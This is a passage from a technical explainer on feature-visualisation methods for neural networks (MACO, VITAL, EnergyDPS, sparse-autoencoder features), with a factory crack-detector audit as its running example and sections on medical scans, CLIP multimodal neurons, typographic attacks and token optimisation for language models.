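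If A and B agree on all of 3,000 photographs chosen at random from normal production, she can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.1 per cent of such photographs. This is weak evidence about synthetic images, which is another reason to run the finished visualisations through B. If the two disagree often, she can replace A's components with B's one at a time, starting with the decoder, until she finds the cause. If B outputs only decisions, close agreement makes the copy more credible but doesn't verify what unit 212 does in service. This procedure is also engineering inference, though each step is a routine software comparison.

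Retraining makes the comparison out of date. Unit 212 keeps its number but may acquire a different role, especially if the supplier starts again from random weights. *Feature Visualization* mentions that one benefit of optimisation is that it can show how features evolve as a network trains. The engineer could label each image with the version of the weights and preprocessing that produced it, and run the old images through each new version. If the activation changed a lot, she would know to make new images. A small change would be less informative, because the unit might still respond to the old image but also to something new.

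### The state of the software libraries

With a verified copy, the engineer still needs software to make the images. Lucid, an early library for feature visualisation, is no longer a practical choice. The open-source registry Ecosyste.ms lists Lucid's repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023. Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2, the current major version of Google's machine-learning framework, and its maintainers described it as "research code, not production code". Luna offers feature visualisation for TensorFlow 2, but its developers also call it research code.

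The status of Lucent, which adapts Lucid for PyTorch, is less clear. The Lucent documentation describes the project as under active development, and the registry records a change in March 2025. But the *torch-lucent* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages, dates the latest release to May 2021. A programmer who made a separate version of Lucent to repair it wrote that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer worked with updated versions of PyTorch and the image-processing library kornia.

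Xplique, a more general toolkit for explaining networks, had a release in February 2026, according to piwheels' *Xplique*. It can apply saliency maps to PyTorch networks, but its repository lists every feature-visualisation method as TensorFlow only. The maintainers recommend TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier because some methods may not work properly with later versions.

Captum, a PyTorch library, is also current, and piwheels' *captum* dates version 0.9.0 to April 2026. It supports most types of PyTorch network, but the algorithms listed in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* do not include feature visualisation. Contributors had been working on a module to continue Lucid's work, but Captum's *Pull requests* lists several of their proposed changes from 2022 as open. For now, the engineer could use Captum to make saliency maps for comparison.

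Horama, a smaller library, is the closest fit for her ResNet-50. Its *Personal toolbox for experimenting with Feature Visualization* describes it as a tool for exploratory research. It works with PyTorch and can maximise any function that turns images into a single number, so it can target unit 212 directly. The user must set the image size and the range of input values to match the network's preprocessing. Horama requires Python 3.7 to 3.10 and Captum 0.9.0 requires 3.10 or later, so using both in one installation requires Python 3.10.

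Before relying on any of this software, she can test it on a problem with a known answer. For a linear unit with weights w and the penalty λ‖x‖², the optimised image should be w/(2λ). If the software produces a different image, it either contains an error or applies another regulariser, which she would need to identify before interpreting an image of unit 212.

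## Choosing a method that works on the network's architecture

Once the engineer has a verified copy of the crack detector, she must choose a method for making the images. The obvious default is the settings that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017 for Inception-V1, but that network has 22 layers and her ResNet-50 has 50. Another supplier might have used a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes information between the lists. On both ResNet-50s and vision transformers, the 2017 settings often produce noise or the same fragment repeated across the picture. Newer methods give clearer pictures by building in assumptions about what an image should look like, which makes it harder to tell which details come from the network.

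### Fourier parameterisation and its failure on later networks

The 2017 method adjusts waves of different frequency rather than individual pixels. The computer keeps a list z with one entry per wave, multiplies it by fixed numbers m that are larger for low frequencies, and adds up the waves to get pixels, a step called the inverse Fourier transform, F⁻¹. The problem becomes

z* = argmax E_τ[f(τ(F⁻¹(z ⊙ m)))]

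where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, τ is a random transformation such as a small shift or rotation, and E_τ is the average over such transformations. The finished image is F⁻¹(z* ⊙ m). The user chooses m, the transformations and the number of steps.

The multipliers slow the growth of noise but don't prevent it. Let g be the gradient with respect to one wave in the image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to that wave's entry in z is mg. A step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes the entry by ηmg and the wave by ηm²g. A fine wave with m = 0.1 grows 100 times more slowly than a broad wave with m = 1 if their gradients are equal, but just as fast if the fine wave's gradient is 100 times larger.

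Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, looked for such noise in a vision transformer. They used the 2017 method to make ten images for each of the transformer's 1,000 output scores, then compared the average strength of each wave with the average over ImageNet's training photographs. The optimised images had far more energy at high frequencies. They did not find this excess in older networks such as VGG, a plain convolutional classifier from 2014. They suggest that the boost to low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep. That is plausible, but a transformer differs from VGG in much more than depth, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from the effects of the other differences.

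Random transformations are the other way to reduce noise. Deeper networks need more of them, and stronger ones, but according to Fel and colleagues no number is enough on modern architectures. Strong transformations can also remove fine details that matter to the engineer. Shrinking or rotating the image may erase a crack two pixels wide, so drawing one would add little to the score the optimiser maximises.

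### MACO: fixed magnitudes and free phases

Fel and colleagues proposed magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO, as a remedy. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmax E_τ[f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))], with r = E|F(x)| over the photographs

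The computer calculates r once, starts from random phases and shifts the waves until they form a picture that activates the unit. Experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase motivated the choice to adjust only the phases. High-frequency noise can no longer build up, and users don't have to tune a penalty weight λ. MACO also needs only two transformations, a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average and a little random noise.

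A linear unit shows what the constraint does. Apart from a constant factor, and the constant b, its activation is

Σ |W_k| r_k cos(φ_k − ψ_k)

where |W_k| and ψ_k are the magnitude and phase of the unit's weights at frequency k. Each term is largest when φ_k = ψ_k, so the finished image combines the phases of the weights with the magnitudes of natural photographs. Where |W_k| is zero, the phase keeps its random starting value, and that part of the picture has nothing to do with the unit. The engineer's software check on a linear unit must change too, because the correct MACO image is no longer w/(2λ).

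The constraint can also hide a feature. A pattern of evenly spaced lines, such as interference from a faulty camera sensor, concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, and MACO cannot produce that concentration. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to be informative, including when it exposes a spurious feature. The engineer could at least calculate r from factory photographs, since close-ups of metal are unlikely to have the same average spectrum as ImageNet.

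Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with direct optimisation of pixels, using 500 ImageNet classes and three networks: two vision transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and a convolutional ResNetV2. MACO did better on all three of their measures:

- Distance from real images of the class, measured in the network's intermediate layers, was 1,097 for MACO and 1,817 for Fourier on ViT, and 1,248 against 1,837 on ResNetV2.
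- FID, a standard measure of how far a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, improved much less, from 258 to 242 on ViT and from 318 to 313 on ResNetV2.
- VGG16, a separate classifier, recognised the intended class in 90 per cent of MACO's images for ResNetV2 and 20 per cent of the Fourier images. For ViT the figures were 50 and 30 per cent.

They also ran an online experiment with 191 participants in September 2023. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, with a square hiding a different part of each, and chose the copy that would activate an output unit more. Some saw MACO images of the unit, some saw Fourier images, and a control group saw none. The units represented 19 ImageNet classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Seeing MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing no images, or by about 2 when a mask hid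 the less important areas. Doubling the odds would raise a score of 60 per cent to 75. Fourier images did not significantly improve the odds compared with no images.

Two details limit this result. Fel and colleagues excluded 17 participants who scored significantly below chance, which could have removed people whom the images misled. The statistical model they chose also assumed that each method helped equally on all three networks, so the analysis doesn't show how much MACO helped on the ViT, the network participants found hardest to predict.

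The scores and the experiment cover only output units, where the right answer is known. An image for "broccoli", for example, should look like broccoli. The three scores compare an image with its class, so they cannot be used on unit 212, which has no class. The engineer could use them to assess the visualisation of the crack score, which is an output, but a good result there would be weak evidence about the unit she wants to understand.

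### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

VITAL, a newer method (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), makes an image whose activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of trying to maximise the unit's activation. For an output unit, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For an inner unit, the method cuts the training photographs into patches, ranks the patches by the unit's average activation and keeps the top 50, each from a different photograph.

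For each channel, the computer sorts every reference's activations from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists, giving targets t₁ to t_n. It sorts the new image's activations in the same way, giving a₁ to a_n, and calculates the loss

(1/n) Σ (a_i − t_i)²

It adds the losses for the chosen channels and layers, includes small penalties for noise, and changes the image to reduce the total.

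Suppose a channel covers four positions and the sorted activations of the reference images average 0, 0, 1 and 8, with one strong response. A new image that repeats the pattern gives 9, 8, 1 and 7, which sort to 1, 7, 8 and 9, and the loss is (1 + 49 + 49 + 1)/4 = 25. Most of the loss comes from the two surplus strong responses, so reducing the loss removes the repetition. But sorting discards position, so rearranging the activations within the channel leaves the loss unchanged. That may be why VITAL has trouble with complicated layouts. Görgün and colleagues report poor images of an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner, and a Persian cat with unrealistic structure. On one transformer, the scorpion and the water snake were not clearly recognisable.

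Visualising an inner unit takes another step, because its reference patches may share an irrelevant background. If the patches that activate a beak unit often contain grass, matching them would put grass in the image. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target unit. By default, it calculates the scores by working backwards through the network and dividing the unit's activation among the earlier activations that produced it. This can remove the grass, but any error in the scores affects the image.

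Görgün and colleagues made three images for each ImageNet class on five networks. They tested whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, could identify each image's class. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP identified at the first attempt.

| Network | Real photographs | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 |
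| ConvNeXt-base | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

The first three networks are convolutional and the last two are transformers. VITAL's advantage is large on all five. On ViT-L-16, CLIP identified VITAL's images more often than it identified real photographs, which suggests that typical examples of a class score higher. The score doesn't measure whether an image shows what the network uses.

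The networks under study recognised 90 to 100 per cent of their own VITAL images, compared with 9 to 66 per cent of their MACO images. The MACO figures are hard to reconcile with those from 2023, when Fel and colleagues found that VGG16 recognised 90 per cent of MACO images made from a ResNetV2. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 recognised only 29 per cent of MACO images made from ResNet50 itself. The experiments used different network versions, image sizes and software, which evidently affect recognition a great deal, so neither figure can be expected to hold on another network.

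Görgün and colleagues also scored inner units, which the MACO study did not include. For 90 units of ResNet50, they compared each unit's activation on its synthetic images with its activation on the 50 ImageNet images that activated it most. Their measure can be read as the chance that a random synthetic image activates the unit more than a random image from those 50. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for Fourier and 0.26 for MACO, so the two methods designed to maximise activation usually produced weaker responses than the best real images. But MACO can do better with tuning. On a different network, Zhou and colleagues tuned it until its images reached activations comparable with those of the top four ImageNet images. The engineer should therefore record the activation of every finished image beside those of her best dataset examples. If an image of unit 212 activates it less than an ordinary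 photograph of a crack does, the image has failed as activation maximisation, even if it looks clear.

Görgün and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, 58 volunteers rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images matched a set of real patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, but the patch-matching task favours it because the method constructs its images to match highly activating patches. In the second study, 42 participants answered questions about four output units and nine inner units of ResNet50. For the inner units, 95 per cent of answers were correct with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with Fourier. VITAL's lead of six percentage points over MACO on nine units is modest, and much smaller than the gap in the CLIP scores.

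VITAL can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. The user sorts the unit's top patches into clusters and makes one image from each cluster. For one ResNet50 channel whose MACO image was confusing, this produced separate images of a burrito and a dog's body.

### Generative priors

A generative prior restricts the search more directly. In a common form, a generator G turns a short list of numbers c into a realistic picture, and the computer solves

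c* = argmax f(G(c))

The finished image is G(c*). At each step the computer generates an image from c, passes it to the network under study and sends the gradient back through both models to c. The user chooses the generator, its training data and how far c may move from ordinary values. Early versions, from about 2016, used generative adversarial networks or autoencoders. Other versions learned a score for how natural an image looked, or pulled each part of the image towards similar patches in a database of training images.

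These methods gave realistic images on large networks years before MACO, but the generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned to produce. One trained on ImageNet has probably seen few close-ups of cracked castings. If the engineer used it to make an image that activates unit 212, it might return tree bark or dried mud, and the engineer would not know whether the network confuses cracks with bark or the generator could not produce anything closer to a crack. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their comparison because a generator's images will score well on realism regardless of what the network under study contributes.

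Recent systems use a text-to-image model as the generator. DiffExplainer, for example, adjusts the numerical form of a text prompt until the resulting pictures activate the target. Zhou and colleagues argue that this restricts the search to pictures a prompt can produce. This may matter little for an output such as "golden retriever", but many inner features have no good description in words.

### Energy-guided diffusion on DINOv3 features

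Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model without a prompt. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw samples from their distribution q(x), which favours natural images with high activations, more strongly as β rises. Each step has three parts:

1. From the current noisy image x_i, the diffusion model estimates the clean picture x̂₀ that it is heading towards.
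2. The model takes its usual denoising step and produces a slightly cleaner image.
3. The computer measures the feature's activation f(x̂₀) and adds ζβ∇f(x̂₀) to the cleaner image, where the gradient is with respect to x_i and ζ is a step size.

The user chooses β, the step sizes and the diffusion model. The method needs no extra training for each new feature. Exact sampling from q would require a correction that nobody can calculate in general, so the third step uses the gradient as a convenient substitute. The proof that the method reaches q applies to the exact version.

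They argue for sampling because the point of highest density in a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but the chance that a sample falls within half the typical distance from the origin is below 10⁻⁶¹. An image has far more than 1,000 dimensions. A single optimised image may therefore resemble nothing the feature normally responds to, even if the optimisation worked perfectly.

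The experiments used a convolutional version of DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, and 100 randomly chosen features with high activations. Zhou and colleagues tuned EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer to reach similar activations (averages of 16.2, 16.5 and 15.3), so that no method could gain clarity by activating the feature much less. The three methods scored 0.58, 0.42 and 0.33 respectively on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of picture quality. On a second measure, NRQM, EnergyDPS scored 6.78, DiffExplainer 6.75 and MACO 4.49.

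Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced the set. The human averages were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, and the two AI raters also put EnergyDPS first. Raters' descriptions of the EnergyDPS sets also agreed slightly more closely.

This is encouraging evidence that the pictures are clearer, but it comes from only four people. The ratings did not include dataset examples, and a clear shared concept may still be the wrong one. The comparison also left out VITAL, so it cannot be used to rank the two newest methods. The result comes from a convolutional network, and whether EnergyDPS works as well on transformers remains to be tested.

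### Realism and faithfulness

Every method makes assumptions. Zhou and colleagues point out that maximising f(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as maximising exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)), so even a simple penalty acts as a prior over images. The methods differ in how much the prior determines. In a simplified case of EnergyDPS, where natural images follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ and the unit is linear with weights w, the sampling distribution q has the same covariance, and its mean moves by βΣw. The prior therefore determines all the variation between samples and, through Σ, also alters the shift that the unit causes.

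A stronger prior usually makes the image more readable, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the image's content comes from the network or from the prior. Fel and colleagues measured part of this trade-off on FlexiViT. The full version of MACO reached an output score of 5.1. Removing the mask, the random crops and the noise one after another raised the score to 11.7, but it also increased the images' distance from real ones from 572 to 707.

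Görgün and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the prior can change the picture by itself. They added images from other classes to VITAL's references for ResNet50 and left the network unchanged. With 20 wrong images, the share of visualisations that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, but ResNet50 still recognised 99.9 per cent. A user who checked the visualisations only against the network under study would not have noticed the problem. When Zhou and colleagues added a text-matching goal to EnergyDPS and strengthened it, the subject of the images changed while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18.

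A more readable image can be less faithful to the network, even when the references are correct. When Görgün and colleagues applied relevance scores to the output for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image kept little besides the cap and its colour. Without the scores, it showed a whole mushroom, which is easier to recognise but includes parts that seem to matter less to the network.

In the factory, this could produce errors in both directions. If most of the cracked parts in the archive come from one batch, VITAL's references for unit 212 may all show the same printed number, and digits could appear in the image even if the unit does not respond to them. If the unit does respond to the number, a diffusion model that draws digits badly could produce images that don't show it. The engineer can test for this by changing the prior and keeping the network fixed. She might make one set of images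 from references that span many batches, another from a single batch and a third with the Fourier method. Details that appear in all three are more likely to be things the unit responds to, but she would still have to test them on real photographs.

### Images of sparse-autoencoder features

The target can also be a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, gives a simple recipe, which maximises

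φ_l(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where φ_l is the l-th entry in the autoencoder's list of features and TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The computer applies random transformations like those of the 2017 method, runs the image through the network as far as the chosen layer, passes the activations to the autoencoder's encoder and reads entry l. The gradient then travels back through the encoder and the network to the pixels.

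If the encoder sets negative values to zero, an inactive feature has no gradient, so optimisation from noise may never start. The user can instead maximise the value before the cut-off, or start from a photograph that activates the feature. Flovik's autoencoder has no cut-off, so its features can be positive or negative. Maximising a feature shows only what makes it positive, so the user should also minimise it to see what makes it negative.

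Flovik's example is a "golf ball" feature in a ResNet-18 trained further on ten ImageNet classes. Circles emerge from the noise and acquire a dimpled texture. This shows that the recipe can work, but it is one unscored example from an easy case, in which single features correspond closely to whole classes. For a vision transformer, Flovik used saliency maps to check the features. He also edited the network's final weights to test how features affect its behaviour, which a synthetic image cannot show. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on other classes.

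On transformers, whether feature visualisation works may depend on using a sparse autoencoder. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) identified the six units that contributed most to a prediction and used MACO to maximise the sum of their activations. They then tested whether the resulting image preserved the information behind the prediction. Top-1 accuracy was 0.11 with a ViT's ordinary units and 0.99 with sparse-autoencoder features. On a second transformer, DINO ViT-S/8, the same change raised it from 0.08 to 0.89.

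On convolutional networks, accuracy fell instead, from 0.92 to 0.83 on ResNet-50 and from 0.79 to 0.48 on a ResNet-50 trained without labels. The engineer therefore has no strong reason to start with an autoencoder for these networks. It might still separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit, but it would be another model to train and check. Yamauchi and colleagues visualised features in groups of six, so their figures don't show that an image of any single feature is accurate.

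### A choice for each network, unit and purpose

For unit 212, the engineer could start with MACO, using magnitudes from factory photographs, and compare the result with VITAL images and the patches VITAL used as references. She has the patches anyway, and Fel and colleagues cite research in which dataset examples helped people more than synthetic images did.

The table combines the published comparisons with engineering judgement. All the comparisons used public research models, and none scored the methods on finding planted faults.

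| Network | Target | Purpose | Suggested method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V1, VGG or similar | Any unit | Generating hypotheses | Fourier with random transformations | Make several images, since one may show only part of what the unit responds to |
| ResNet, DenseNet or ConvNeXt | Output score | Recognisable picture of a class | VITAL | Check the reference photographs for wrong or one-sided examples |
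| ResNet or similar | Inner unit, training images available | Generating hypotheses | MACO and VITAL side by side | Compare activations with those of the best dataset examples |
| ResNet or similar | Inner unit, no training images | Generating hypotheses | MACO with magnitudes from similar photographs | It cannot show patterns with an unusual spectrum |
| Vision transformer | Output score | Recognisable picture of a class | VITAL | Some classes still fail |
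| Vision transformer | Inner feature | Generating hypotheses | Sparse autoencoder, then MACO | The evidence comes from groups of features |
| Large convolutional network such as DINOv3 | Sparse-autoencoder feature | Seeing a range of natural examples | EnergyDPS | The diffusion model may omit or invent details |
| Any | Any unit | Looking for unnatural cues, such as sensor patterns | Fourier or another weak prior | Expect noise, and test suspicions on real inputs |
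| Any | Output score | Illustration for a general audience | Generative prior | Do not use the picture as evidence about the network |

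## Applying the method to medical, driving, multimodal and language systems

The comparisons of MACO, VITAL and the other methods all used networks trained on ordinary photographs. Feature visualisation has had less success on medical scans, which are harder to regularise and read. Its clearest success outside ImageNet classifiers came with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, where it helped researchers to find units that respond to written words and to predict a way of fooling the model. Language models required a different search method because text cannot change by small amounts.

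### Medical scans

*Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) studies a network that outlines tumours on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. This task is called segmentation, and it involves labelling every point in the scan rather than the scan as a whole. The researchers visualised the network's filters by maximising f(x) with a penalty, as on photographs. The network's input has four channels, so each visualisation was also a four-channel image. Without regularisation, the optimisation often produced extreme pixel values or random repeating patterns that activated the filter strongly but had no visual meaning. The researchers therefore added regularisers that favour robust shapes and patterns.

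A four-channel image is hard to view even when it isn't noise. Each channel can be displayed as a separate greyscale image, but the filter may respond to a combination of channels, such as tissue that is bright in one and dark in another. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, notes that the same study also used Network Dissection, which compares where a filter is active with regions that people have labelled. This method uses real scans, so it complements the synthetic images.

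*Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) reports a similar problem with networks trained on brain scans. Plain optimisation produced uninformative images that lacked the gradual changes in intensity between neighbouring pixels found in natural images. The researchers tried several regularisers and settings to obtain meaningful images. This is reasonable for exploration, but it carries the same risk as picking the clearest of several runs.

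In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) asked whether activation maximisation works for medical imaging. Carloni first applied it to the final neurons of convolutional networks trained on natural images, with encouraging results that included possible signs of dataset bias. On medical images, Carloni concluded that simple activation maximisation was not sufficient to give visual insight. Accuracy could rise as interpretability fell, so an unreadable visualisation is not a sign of a bad classifier. Carloni also proposed remedies based on the regularities of medical images. The study leaves open how well MACO or VITAL would work on the same scans, since the negative conclusion applies only to the simple method.

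These three studies provide evidence about research models built for a real domain. Other medical specialities may have even less evidence. *Computational pathology in renal disease* (2022), a review of software for analysing kidney tissue, contains no direct example of activation maximisation from its own field and uses one from brain pathology instead. It also defines the method as finding the parts of an input that matter most to the output, which is closer to a saliency map. A hospital that reads "activation maximisation" in a supplier's report should therefore check whether the supplier generated new images or marked areas on existing scans.

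### Regularisers, readers and examples for specialist data

The standard regularisers rely on assumptions about photographs, some of which are wrong for scans. The problems and remedies in the table are engineering inferences, since none of the medical studies above compares all of them.

| Assumption | Why it may fail on a scan | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting, rotating or resizing an image does not change its meaning | Size and position can be part of a diagnosis, as with an enlarged heart | Allow only the variation found between real scans |
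| The channels behave like red, green and blue | A computed tomography (CT) scan has one channel, and the channels of an MRI scan are not colours | Measure how the channels vary together in real scans |
| Overall brightness is arbitrary | CT values have a physical meaning: water is 0 and air is about −1,000 | Limit the optimisation to values the scanner can produce |
| Neighbouring pixels should be similar | Calcium deposits on a mammogram can be tiny bright specks | Repeat the run with weaker smoothing |
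| ImageNet has a suitable average spectrum | The spectrum of a scan depends on the body part and the machine | Calculate MACO's magnitudes from comparable scans |
| The generative prior can draw the relevant feature | A generator that has seen few examples of a disease may replace it with healthy tissue | Compare the result with one from a weaker prior |

The second problem is finding someone who can read the result. Most people can recognise dog fur, but *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* points out that structures in medical images are not obvious and are hard to interpret. Suppose a unit in a lung-scan classifier produces an image of pale, rounded blobs. An engineer cannot tell whether they resemble tumours or blood vessels seen end-on. A radiologist could judge better, but has trained on scans of real bodies, which may never produce an image like this one.

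Carloni also studied a design that avoids some of this difficulty. It classifies breast masses by comparing parts of a mammogram with prototypes, which are typical parts learned during training. An expert radiologist assessed the quality of the prototypes, whether their activation made clinical sense and whether the overall explanations were relevant. Carloni concluded that the explanations were in line with a radiologist's viewpoint. However, developers must build prototypes into the network from the start, so the design doesn't help someone audit a finished network that lacks them.

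The third problem is a shortage of real examples. Carloni says large medical datasets are hard to assemble because of heavy regulation, privacy concerns and the difficulty of acquiring images. VITAL normally uses 50 reference images, and a hospital may not have 50 patients with a rare disease. If the 50 images came from only three patients, they could share a scanner mark, just as the factory's references could share a batch number. The basic method of feature visualisation needs no labelled scans, but without real scans nobody can check whether the unit responds to the disease or to something else in the picture.

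### Driving and industrial inspection

None of the medical, CLIP or language studies measures how well feature visualisation performs on a road scene or a production line. The nearest work is *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the lead developer of MACO. It includes an application to FRSign, a dataset of French railway signals, but its interactive demonstration of MACO explains the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet. Fel also found that when real users tried saliency maps on realistic tasks, the maps could reveal biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. This finding doesn't measure feature visualisation, but it suggests that any explanation method that works in the laboratory may be less useful in a workplace.

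Carmakers and manufacturers may have unpublished results, so a handful of studies on other subjects doesn't show that nobody has tried the method. But the factory engineer has no published error rate to use and must measure her own.

### CLIP units that respond to pictures and written words

OpenAI trained CLIP's vision and language networks together so that a picture and its caption would receive similar lists of numbers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the vision network, concentrating on the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized version, RN50-x4. For each unit, they made feature visualisations, searched for the dataset examples that activated it most, and turned English words into pictures to see which words activated it.

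Some units responded to one subject in several forms. The best-known example responded to photographs of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider". Others responded to countries, emotions or famous people. The researchers used all three kinds of evidence to assess a sample of 50 units. They judged 76 per cent interpretable (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 88 per cent), 18 per cent polysemantic with some interpretable aspects and 6 per cent uninterpretable.

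Feature visualisation was only part of the discovery. According to the article's contribution notes, Goh and colleagues first noticed the Spider-Man unit among the dataset examples, and Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. The visualisations still added details the researchers did not know to look for. One of the first images for a unit associated with South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", the title of a South African television drama.

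A unit with so many kinds of stimulus is hard to show in one picture, so Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a theme such as faces or text. They collect pictures of the theme and train a simple linear classifier, with weights w, to distinguish them from ordinary pictures using the activations of an earlier layer. They then maximise

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

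where g(x) is the list of earlier activations, f turns that list into the target unit's activation and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) gives little weight to earlier activations that hardly affect the target.

Suppose two earlier activations are 2 and 3, their theme weights are 0.5 and 4, and the gradient is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The added term is 2 × 0.5 × 1 + 3 × 4 × 0 = 1. Without the gradient it would be 1 + 12 = 13, and 12 of that would come from an activation that belongs to the theme but has no effect on the unit. Goh and colleagues tried leaving out the gradient and got much worse images. The theme is still an extra assumption, so a face in the face-themed image is weaker evidence than a face that appears without steering.

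The researchers also examined weaker activations. For a unit that responded most strongly to the word "Ghana", they labelled more than 400 images without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols, while the much more common medium activations seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. An image optimised to maximise the unit's activation could therefore suggest a harmless flag detector and miss the response to ethnicity, which matters most in an audit for bias.

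A catalogue of units can also omit information that the network encodes. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a companion post, reports that CLIP could often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. The researchers could not find a San Francisco unit, and suspected that the information lay in a direction or some more complex arrangement of activations. The factory's network could likewise encode batch numbers without having a unit for them.

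### Predicting and confirming typographic attacks

If a unit responds to both an object and its written name, writing that name on a different object might make the classifier mislabel it, which is called a typographic attack. One CLIP unit responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, which suggested that adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI confirmed this and found that handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

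In a larger test, the researchers printed a short text at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The classifier, a linear model trained on CLIP's features, classified 74.2 per cent of images correctly before the attacks. An attack succeeded if the classifier's first choice became the intended wrong class, and images already in that class did not count.

| Text added | Intended wrong class | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
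|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Inspecting units | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | Searching through class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting units | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting units | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels. These attacks are the best example of exploratory images leading to a separate test of behaviour, because the researchers' idea could have failed and they tested it on images they had not used to form it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* doesn't give the number of candidate texts that failed, so we can't work out from the success rates how often a prediction based on a unit comes true. The shark attack also shows that trying out class names could find the same weakness without looking inside the network.

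This benchmark evidence comes from a research model tested on ImageNet photographs, and it may not extend to larger models of the same family. Goh and colleagues had difficulty making feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and could not explain why.

### Why gradient ascent fails on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A unit's activation has a gradient with respect to the embedding, so a computer can change these numbers slightly to raise the activation, just as it changes pixels. Unlike a slightly brighter pixel, which is still a valid pixel, a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token.

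Suppose that each word's embedding is a single number e, with "cat" at 0, "dog" at 0.6 and "lion" at 1.8, and that a unit's activation is 10e − 5e². Gradient ascent from "cat" reaches the maximum activation of 5 at e = 1, but no word has that embedding. Rounding to the nearest word, "dog", lowers the activation only to 4.2, but real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and the drop can be far greater.

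Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, describe an earlier attempt at feature visualisation on BERT, a language model from Google. In 2018, Alex Bäuerle and James Wexler optimised in a continuous space using the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, which replaces the choice of one token with a weighted mixture that can change smoothly. They then moved to the nearest tokens, but the activation could be low after that step. Thompson and colleagues count the attempt as unsuccessful, although others had moderate success with the same idea on smaller models.

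Trying every possible text is not feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ texts of 12 tokens. Even changing a single token in one 12-token text allows about 600,000 alternatives.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method developed for attacking language models, uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements. It represents each token as a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, and computes the gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position to estimate how much each replacement would change the activation. It then runs the model on a sample of promising replacements and keeps the best.

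It has to try them because the estimates can be badly wrong. In the example, the slope at "cat" is 10, so the estimated gain is 6 for "dog" and 18 for "lion". The true gains are 4.2 and 1.8. The gradient describes what happens very close to "cat", and "lion" is too far away for a good estimate.

### Fluent dreaming and the example neuron

Thompson and colleagues extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also favours fluent text. It maximises

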